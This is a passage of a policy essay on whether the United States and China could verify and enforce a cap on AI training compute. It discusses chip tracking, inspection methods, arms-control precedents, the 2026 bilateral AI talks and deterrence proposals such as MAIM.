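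The software was voluntary at first, so smugglers could decline to install it, as Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*. It also can't switch off a chip that turns up in the wrong country. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use the software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reported that the requirement covers more than 100,000 chips, and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections but has not disclosed any penalties. For comparison, Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023.

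A chip's location doesn't show who is using it, since a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without importing any. TecnoAndroid notes that American rules on such remote access took effect on 19 November. A treaty would need similar records of customers, because otherwise a state could do forbidden training on another country's properly registered chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported advanced AI chips, so that officials can tell whether somebody has diverted them to China or another country of concern. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval the act needed agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. It had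 not become law as of 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reported that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

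The bill's requirements may turn out to be weak. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) discusses the version that a House committee passed in March. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, reads it as allowing several mechanisms, including signals from the chip and "periodic on-site audits", and letting the Commerce Department choose just one. The department would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise an owner can prepare for them. She is right, because the 143 chips in the sampling calculation above give a 90% chance of detection only if the owner doesn't know which ones the inspectors will ask for and can't bring the missing ones back in time.

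The Act would help to enforce export controls, but it would not verify a treaty. It tracks American chips abroad, so China could not use it to check data centres in Texas, and the United States could not use it to check chips that Huawei makes in China. Verifying a limit on both countries would require the same records from factories in each. Still, the Act would give officials practice in tracking millions of chips, which nobody has yet done.

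### What smuggling reveals about the count

American export controls are an unplanned test of how well a government can track chips, and the results are not encouraging. In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Taiwan began its first criminal prosecution for AI chip smuggling in May. The Next Web (2026) reported that after the crackdown a server with Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $1 million on China's grey market, nearly double the American list price. The high price suggests that the controls make chips scarcer in China, but buyers there can still get them.

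An investigation of transactions between 2022 and 2025 by the nonprofit C4ADS identified Nvidia chips worth $13.4 million moving along smuggling routes in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware. It also linked $4.6 billion in hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a company in Singapore that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang says that Nvidia has "counted every one" of its chips there. At the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, $4.6 billion would buy about 147,000 chips. A physical count on that scale is practical if Huang is right, but if he is wrong, enough chips for several frontier training runs may have gone missing from a single customer.

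According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, Senator Mike Rounds's office said that reports had identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks, each with transactions above $100 million. At the grey-market price, $100 million buys about 100 servers, which hold 800 chips in total. Even at the speed assumed in the table, which is low for a B300, those chips could perform 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 180 days. That is five times the treaty's limit but only a twentieth of 10^26. One existing network could therefore supply a run that breaks a limit as low as the treaty's, but breaking a limit of 10^26 would take roughly 20 such networks, or one much larger than any yet proven.

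### Learning what the chips compute

Inspectors who have found a chip still need to know what it has been used for. In Shavit's design, each chip's built-in software stops it briefly at random moments, perhaps once every ten days, and copies the part of the model it holds. The chip then calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that would change completely if a single number in the copy changed, and stores it where the owner can't alter it. The owner keeps the copy and, when inspectors read the fingerprint, must show a training record that leads to a model with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint from a single chip that hasn't been tampered with is enough to expose a whole training run.

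The number of chips to inspect depends on what share of all the chips the run uses. Suppose it lasts a year and uses a share q. Each chip saves f fingerprints a day on average, and inspectors want to catch the run within T days of its end with probability p. Shavit's formula then gives the number of inspections a year as

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−fT)))

With f at 0.1, T at 30 days and p at 90%, a run that uses 4,000 of a state's 100,000 chips requires about 60 inspections a year. The same run requires about 6,000 inspections a year if the state owns ten million chips.

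Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could catch any training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world. He assumed ten million chips, each about three times as fast as an H100, and 1,000 inspections a year per inspector. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021. By Shavit's arithmetic, checking a limit of 10^26 FLOP would take only 23 inspectors, while a limit of 10^24 would take about 2,300, eight times as many as the IAEA had. The world probably has more than ten million AI chips by now, so these estimates should be somewhat higher.

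#### Records inside the chip

This method depends on the chip's records being accurate. Many chips have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. Confidential Computing goes further by letting two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of it. Together, these features could produce signed certificates showing which code and data went into a model. Baker and colleagues mention that developers have already released a limited version of such certificates.

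But the owner keeps the chip for years, and Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat its protections. He relies on inspectors to find the damage. The features also have a poor security record. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module. Some such flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

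A rival state may not trust the manufacturer either. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) add in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. China would therefore struggle to rule out a hidden function in Nvidia's chips, and the United States would have the same problem with Huawei's. Harack and colleagues expect new features to take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

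#### Devices outside the chip

Separate devices avoid some of these problems. A network tap records a random sample of the data passing between servers. Training a large model usually makes chips exchange far more data than answering users' questions does, so even a fairly simple tap could give a state reason to suspect undeclared training. Harack and colleagues think states could design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of concentrated work. Taps don't have to be fast, so older factories could make them while both sides watch. Taps could also be used for spying or sabotage, so both states would have to examine the same simple design and take some of the finished devices apart. Baker and colleagues regard analysing the recorded traffic as an unsolved problem, because nobody has yet shown how to use it to prove that a data centre did only the declared work.

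Power meters and other sensors estimate a site's total computing, so inspectors can look for unexplained work. Embedded evaluators could do the same with a company's own records. The limits inspectors can check depend on how accurate the sensors are. If the sensors are off by 3% at a site with 100,000 chips, a state could hide the work of 3,000 chips, or about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 180 days. That is well below a limit of 10^26 FLOP but 19 times a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

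Inspectors can test the declared work by repeating parts of it. A developer saves its model at many points during training, and inspectors choose some of the intervals between saves, run them again from the saved starting point and compare the results with the developer's. If a run has 10,000 intervals and the developer has falsified 1% of them, checking 230 at random gives a 90% chance of finding a false one. Rerunning those 230 takes 2.3% of the original run's computing.

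Chips don't always reproduce a calculation exactly, however, so inspectors must accept small differences. A developer might fabricate a record that stays within this margin without having done the training, and researchers are still working on tests to detect this. Repeating declared work also doesn't detect undeclared work, so Baker and colleagues pair it with sensors.

All these methods will sometimes raise false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate the particular site, and only later demand a temporary shutdown or partial penalties.

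### Proving what ran without showing it

A state won't let a rival inspect its best model or see what its army computes. But during training, it can commit to a set of files without revealing them by handing over their cryptographic hashes, which serve as digital fingerprints. If it later substituted different files, their hashes wouldn't match.

Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which both states build and guard a neutral data centre. The state under inspection brings its real files there in encrypted form, and the centre's computers confirm that the files match the fingerprints. The computers then repeat some of the training or run the inspectors' tests, and release only the result. The tests can also stay secret, so the developer can't prepare its model for them. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that such tools could make AI agreements credible without forcing states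 or companies to expose their secrets.

Baker and colleagues describe a way to divide control over such a site. The inspecting state provides and guards the computers so it can trust the answers. The inspected state controls the room around them. It watches the operators, searches people as they leave and blocks radio signals, so no more information gets out than the two states have agreed.

Inspectors' tests need to release very little information. A thousand answers of "pass" or "fail" contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, while a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte even at one byte each. But a single well-chosen question could still reveal something valuable, such as whether a model has learned from submarine recordings, so the inspected state would want to restrict the kinds of test inspectors may run.

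Military computing is harder to check because even its location may be secret. Harack and colleagues suggest that states keep AI chips away from other sensitive equipment, so that inspectors can examine the chips without seeing that equipment. They also want research into data centres built in containers, which inspectors could check before the military moved them to an undisclosed location.

Negotiators could also let each army keep a fixed number of chips that nobody inspects. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, an army with 5,000 exempt chips would need 19 months to reach it, so inspectors might accept the exemption if they had some other way to check after a year. If the limit were 10^24, the same chips would reach it in six days, so almost no military chips could be exempt.

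### Searching for sites that nobody declared

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes between methods that need little or no access to the other country, those that need its consent and those that need special hardware. A search for secret sites depends mainly on the first kind, because a state won't consent to an inspection of a building it denies having. Scher and colleagues would combine supply records, electricity use, public sources and intelligence, and add inspections on demand when these raised suspicion.

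Satellites can reveal a new building with heavy cooling equipment and a large power line, but not whether the computers inside contain AI chips. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images as a supplement. Governments would be unlikely to notice 20 extra servers in a university basement.

People may be a better source. Sixteen thousand chips need electricians, engineers and accountants, and some of them may talk. If 200 people know about a secret project and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that somebody will is 87%. If only 20 people know, it is 18%. But workers may never come forward if the state would punish their families. Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest, because they need no new technology, but that nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government.

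The US Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, that would give whistleblowers on chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information. It would also require an investigation within 60 days of any credible report. A treaty could offer something similar, along with asylum for people who can't safely stay in their own country.

Intelligence agencies can look for breaches without anyone's permission by intercepting messages, breaking into computers or recruiting spies. But a government that learns of a breach this way may be unable to prove it publicly without exposing its source, and other treaty members may not believe its accusation.

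#### Training in several places at once

A state might also divide a forbidden run among many small sites. A hundred sites with 160 chips each have as many chips as one site with 16,000, and none of them looks unusual from above. Developers have already trained models across separate sites, but under easier conditions. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres connected by its own fast network. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on machines on three continents. That run used a trillion tokens, which implies about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10^26.

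These examples don't show how efficient a secret run of 10^26 FLOP over ordinary connections would be. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which spreading out a run barely reduces its efficiency, so inspectors must watch small data centres too. That is sensible for a treaty meant to last. Dividing a run defeats a search for large buildings, but it does little against a good chip registry, because the run still needs at least as many chips. This is probably the strongest argument for beginning with the registry.

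### Which limits could states check?

In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on the computations inside each other's data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They assumed that governments want to succeed, and they counted the five years from the start of that effort.

Some cruder limits could be checked now, without untested electronics, if both sides admitted inspectors. The two sides could agree not to build any new data centre with more than 100,000 chips, and satellites, power records and visits would expose most breaches. They could also shut down a declared site and let inspectors watch it, or allow random counts of the chips there. These measures would slow the growth of computing at known sites, but inspectors still wouldn't know how large a training run the remaining chips had carried out.

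Checking a cap of about 10^26 FLOP on each training run probably needs several more years of engineering, because states would have to build and test the taps, the sensors and the neutral data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls for exercises in which people try to evade the system. Two friendly governments could do this fairly cheaply. One would carry out a run of agreed size somewhere in its territory, and the other would try to find it. Governments would learn more about the chance of detection from a few such trials than from further estimates on paper.

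Even a verified compute limit would be only a proxy for safety. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on pretraining compute as a stand-in for a better rule, such as international approval of a developer's evidence that its model is safe.

States may never be able to reliably verify a cap of 10^24 without inspecting ordinary offices and universities. Better chips and training methods also reduce the equipment needed to reach the same capability each year. For this reason, Baker and colleagues think states can't prevent violations indefinitely. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced models and gain time to prepare defences, and they think states could gain more time by also limiting chip manufacturing.

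States have even less chance of checking a ban on research ideas. In 2017, Google researchers trained the original transformer on eight chips in three and a half days, and the treaty would let anyone keep 16 much faster chips without monitoring. A method that makes training ten times more efficient could fit on a sheet of paper. Inspectors might notice it later if an approved run produced a surprisingly strong model, but taps and satellites couldn't detect it if a government only stored the idea for future use. States would then have to rely on the treaty's interviews, informants and spies to prove that none of several thousand researchers had kept a discovery secret.

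## Would the United States and China accept and uphold a limit?

A government may refuse inspections even when it is not cheating, because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also learn things that would help a rival attack. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this problem explains why states seldom agree to limit their weapons, although an agreement would save both sides the cost of an arms race. In their account, each state expects the other to cheat if inspectors see too little, so an agreement is possible only if some level of access is enough to deter cheating without making the inspected state too vulnerable.

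Their main example is Iraq in the 1990s. Saddam Hussein's government had got rid of most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing the UN inspectors who could have confirmed it. It had some reason to obstruct them, because American intelligence was using the inspections to eavesdrop on his security services. In December 1998, American and British aircraft bombed several buildings belonging to those services.

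Inspectors in a data centre would learn where to aim a missile or a cyberattack, how the owner connects its chips, and perhaps which ones the army uses. Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are even more sensitive, because an inspector who copied them would have the model itself. The US government already guards access to its companies' best models closely. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Officials who gave that order would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors examine the computers that hold those models.

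Suppose an agreement is worth $50 billion a year to a state, but inspections thorough enough to deter cheating carry a 5% chance each year of leaking secrets worth $2 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion a year, so the state refuses. If neutral data centres and similar methods cut the chance of a leak to 1%, the expected loss falls to $20 billion and the state should accept. Better verification technology can therefore make governments more willing to sign, and also make cheating easier to catch.

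### Three treaties and what they could check

In 1972, the first SALT agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers the United States and the Soviet Union could have. Each side counted the other's silos by satellite and promised not to hide its own or interfere with the satellites, so no foreign inspector had to enter either country. The count also revealed little that a rival could exploit, because concrete protected the silos and the missile submarines could hide at sea.

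But the agreement limited launchers, not warheads, so both sides put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals grew rapidly under the cap. A limit on the number of chips would have the same weakness if developers kept getting more out of each one.

The Los Angeles Times quotes Amodei's argument that capping missiles reduced the potential for destruction "while preserving each country's deterrent". The comparison with AI seems weakest on deterrence. Once each superpower could destroy the other, another hundred missiles added little to its security, so it gave up little by accepting a cap. Nobody knows of a level of AI capability beyond which a state would gain little from more.

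The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections. Seismometers could detect large underground tests, but they could not always distinguish small ones from earthquakes. The United States wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors and had come down to seven visits a year. The Soviet Union offered two or three and suspected that the visits were a cover for spying. The treaty therefore banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which both countries could detect without visits. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and nearly all of the later tests were underground.

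A partial limit on AI could fail in a similar way if, for example, a ban on very large data centres pushed training into smaller ones. AI training is also harder to detect than a nuclear test. Other countries can pick up the tremors from an underground explosion without the tester's consent, but a training run sends out no comparable signal. By 1996, seismology had improved enough for many governments to sign a ban on all tests, backed by a worldwide network of sensors, although the treaty has still not entered into force. AI negotiators may not have three decades to improve their instruments.

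The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development and possession of biological weapons but provides no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat. Countries later spent years negotiating a system of inspections. In 2001, the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence work and companies' secrets, which are the two sides of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe.

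AI resembles biology in that the same equipment and knowledge serve peaceful and military purposes, so inspectors would have to judge what people were doing with them. But a frontier training run would be harder to hide than a weapons laboratory, because it needs thousands of scarce chips while a laboratory can fit in an ordinary building. No major power thinks it could do without advanced AI, whereas governments could give up biological weapons fairly easily because most armies saw little use for them. The United States renounced its own in 1969, before the treaty banning them existed.

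### Amodei's four kinds of agreement

Amodei's September essay ranks possible agreements with rival states from the most feasible to the least. Each would require inspectors to see different things:

| Agreement | What inspectors would have to establish | What they might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, dangerous uses | Whether a state or its companies' models help to make biological weapons | Military and medical research |
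| Shared testing before release | Whether the model that passed is the one the company uses | The model's weaknesses and the secret tests |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Whether a new model is helping to build the next one | Research methods and daily work |
| Full pacing or a pause | How many chips are training models anywhere in the country | The size, location and military use of its computing |

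A ban on dangerous uses might prohibit states from producing biological weapons with AI and from letting users do so. Nobody could verify the first promise much better than they can verify compliance with the existing Biological Weapons Convention. The second is easier to check, because the other government can ask a publicly available model for forbidden help. Both governments also want to keep such help from terrorists. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that in May, after Trump and Xi had met in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models".

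Even this agreement might restrict China more than it appears to. Chinese companies have released many strong open models, and users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy. A serious ban might therefore require those companies to stop publishing their most capable models, while closed American models would need only better filters.

Under Amodei's plan, shared testing would cover dangers such as cyberattacks and could go through a global standards body. The easiest version would be for the two countries to exchange testing methods and each test its own models, but neither could be sure that the other had tested honestly. A joint test would give more assurance. However, a thorough test of hacking ability may produce working attacks, which neither army would want to share.

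Amodei argues that a speed limit on self-improvement, slowing it from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", gives up "relatively little strategic advantage". That is plausible if both sides slow down, but inspectors could detect a breach only from inside the companies. Amodei ranks the speed limit as more feasible than a pause in all large training runs because it requires less of governments. A pause would require each country to give up much more, but it might be easier to check, because inspectors could watch declared data centres shut down. If mutual suspicion is the main obstacle, that could make a pause easier to trust.

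### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials have not yet reached the second of these levels. The two governments held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, they discussed AI in their trade negotiations for the first time, at the eighth round in New York. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the discussion, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman cited in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI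 hotline*, but it continued to write "AI".

Neither government has to limit anything to use the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that officials haven't said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree which ones were serious enough to pass on. He thinks an AI agent breaking into websites in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

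Governments would learn far more from frequent reports of small incidents than from reports of disasters alone, but each report would also reveal to a rival where the reporting country's defences had failed. A channel only for disasters would be easier to agree on but would give negotiators almost no practice in sharing evidence.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the next talks to include an exchange of "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Two weeks later, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) told Chinese readers that the talks should next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. States may therefore start with evaluation, as companies have.

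Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Governments can easily make such promises when no army wants to hand these decisions to AI anyway, and it is nearly impossible to check whether they keep them.

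The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place. The two presidents are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What China says it wants

Chinese leaders talk about safety and cooperation but have not publicly offered to slow development. In Shenzhen, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Six days earlier, foreign minister Wang Yi had asked for more cooperation on AI and objected to treating too many issues as security matters, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Beijing sees American chip controls as a leading example of this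 practice.

Some Chinese researchers also doubt the motives of the American companies asking for limits. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed to reports that Anthropic had filed for a share listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion days before it called for a pause. American critics have made a similar complaint, but it carries more weight in China because Anthropic also campaigns for tighter controls on Chinese access to chips.

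Chinese companies have accepted some voluntary safety duties. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and in December of that year 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a set of Chinese commitments that covers safety teams and testing but not the pace of development. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Such a company already faces a limit that its rivals don't, so a common limit might appeal to it only if the chip ban were relaxed.

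China prefers to discuss global AI rules through international bodies. In July 2025, it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai. The following month, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue among governments, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel and the dialogue deal only with civilian AI and cannot impose a limit. A shared scientific account of the risks could still make agreement easier, because governments that disagree about the danger will value a limit differently.

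The United States has resisted giving such bodies more power. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He might still accept a deal with Xi alone, since the incident channel is also bilateral. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support, VOA reported.

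### How the size of the American lead matters

Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. That is close to Amodei's estimate of six to 12 months. Both estimates compare models that companies have announced or released. American companies have kept some of their strongest models to themselves for months, so their researchers may be further ahead than these estimates suggest. Chinese companies may be holding models back too.

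McGuire argues that cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. If the United States were three years ahead, it could slow down for a year without much fear of losing its place. If the two were level, each would give up about the same by stopping. With a gap of seven months, the United States wants to keep its lead and China can realistically hope to overtake it.

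The form of a limit also affects which side it favours. Suppose China needs eight months to reach the level of today's American models. If both countries halve their speed, China will need 16 months, so a speed limit that looks equal would double the time it stays behind. If both accept a fixed ceiling at today's American level, the United States has to stop while China continues for eight months and catches up. Washington should therefore prefer a speed limit and Beijing a ceiling. They could compromise on a ceiling slightly above the current American level, which both would raise slowly once China has reached it.

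A small lead also makes cheating more dangerous. A secret project that gained three months could overturn a two-month lead but not an eight-month one. As the gap between the countries narrows, they may find it easier to agree on equal terms but need much faster inspections to trust each other.

### Are export controls a bargaining chip or an obstacle?

Amodei said in November that he wants to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He has argued for the controls since at least early 2025, when he said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that however cheap training became, a developer with more money and chips could always train a better model. On this reasoning, export controls keep China from building the best models, though it can still build good ones. They also make a slowdown safer for the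 United States by protecting its lead.

Controls give China a reason to accept a limit only if accepting one could get them lifted. If the United States intends to keep them whatever China does, they may buy time but won't help in negotiations. Chinese officials may also conclude that a safety agreement, like the controls, is meant to keep China behind.

Recent events suggest that the controls also make talks harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The rules require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a news aggregator's summary. China threatened countermeasures. It has some leverage, because its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony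 to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Since Bessent and He also run the trade talks, a quarrel over chips could easily interrupt the AI dialogue. China similarly suspended nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP in May that the two sides should discuss chips in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. Separate meetings would help with an incident channel, but negotiators could hardly leave chips out of talks on a training limit, because inspectors would count chips to check compliance and access to them is the main benefit America could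 offer in return.

That offer may be losing value. Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it can buy with a licence, because it wants to build its own. He thinks Chinese chipmakers are "probably many years behind", which would leave the United States with leverage for some time, mainly through chips better than the H200. Trump has suggested that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. If he sells them without conditions, the United States will have given up its best offer.

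A sensible bargain would be for the United States to supply China with registered chips in exchange for inspections. It could deliver the chips in instalments and stop if China turned inspectors away. Even one instalment could be dangerous, because 50,000 chips running at the speed used in earlier examples could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 58 days. The chips would therefore have to go to sites where inspectors were already at work.

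### What would happen after a breach?

If one state breaches the limit, the simplest response is for the other to abandon it too. This requires no court or ally's consent, but governments can be slow to do it. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles but did not leave the treaty until 2019. Diplomats tried to save it in the meantime, which was reasonable because a few more missiles would not decide a war. A five-year delay would be far too long for AI. The threat to abandon the limit also works only if the state that complied can still catch up, as in the race between companies.

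Cutting off chips would hurt a country that depends on imports, but only slowly. If a state has a million chips and buys another 500,000 a year, a cutoff after a breach would stop the new purchases but leave it with the million, so a secret training run on 100,000 of them could continue. The punishment is also unequal, because the United States and its allies can deny China advanced chips, while China can only hold back minerals and other supplies that American manufacturers need.

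Sanctions would be hard to impose on China or the United States because each can veto UN sanctions against itself, and either economy is so large that punishing it would be expensive for everyone else. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided the veto problem with a "snapback" rule, under which old UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025. An AI agreement could copy the rule by making agreed penalties automatic unless its members voted to waive them. Members would then not have to agree on whether to respond, although a superpower could still ignore the penalties.

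*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a more forceful kind of deterrence. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could give the rival permanent dominance. The threatened power could spy on the project, corrupt the training run with a covert cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If every government expects this, none should try to win the race alone. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers, and believe it already describes the world to some extent. They recommend that governments state clearly what would provoke an attack and build large data centres away from cities.

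MAIM's advantage over a treaty is that it doesn't depend on a rival's consent. It could also back up a treaty by making a secret project less likely to succeed. But a government would have to act before the project finished, on evidence that might be wrong. Jason Ross Arnold made this objection in an essay for the magazine AI Frontiers, arguing that such deterrence has an observability problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is running a forbidden project in a given year, that intelligence agencies detect a real project 90% of the time, and that they raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. One alarm in three would then be false. A president might risk a cyberattack on those odds, but bombing a nuclear power would be reckless.

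Under MAIM, a state threatens to attack a rival for crossing a line that nobody has measured, whereas under nuclear deterrence it threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see. A state that feared a MAIM attack would have good reason to bury its data centres or spread them out, which would make honest inspections harder. The threat would also revive the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because a state that declared its data centres to inspectors would be giving its rival a list of targets.

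Sabotage may also delay a project less than its supporters hope. A developer saves its model regularly during training, so an attack that destroyed the chips might spare the partly trained model and the researchers who know how to finish it. MAIM is probably most useful as a reason to negotiate, since a government that fears an attack on its data centres has more to gain from rules that make such an attack unnecessary.

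### Countries outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both paused frontier AI development, a third country that continued would catch up in perhaps two years.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a partly encouraging precedent. States without nuclear weapons promised not to build them and accepted inspections in return for access to help with civilian nuclear power. Nearly every country joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three have nuclear weapons, as does North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. An AI agreement could offer chips and access to strong models to countries that let inspectors in. But four exceptions in half a century might be too many if a single uncontrolled AI could cause a catastrophe.

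The supply of chips gives the two powers more control over outsiders than they had with uranium, which many countries can mine. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. A country cut off from both would struggle to build a frontier model from scratch. It could still use chips it already had to improve an open model, so members would also have to decide whether to let their own companies keep releasing open models.

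The United States and China would need Taiwan's help to register new chips at the factory. China claims the island and does not recognise its government, and Xi warned Trump about Taiwan in the same meeting where they discussed AI safety.
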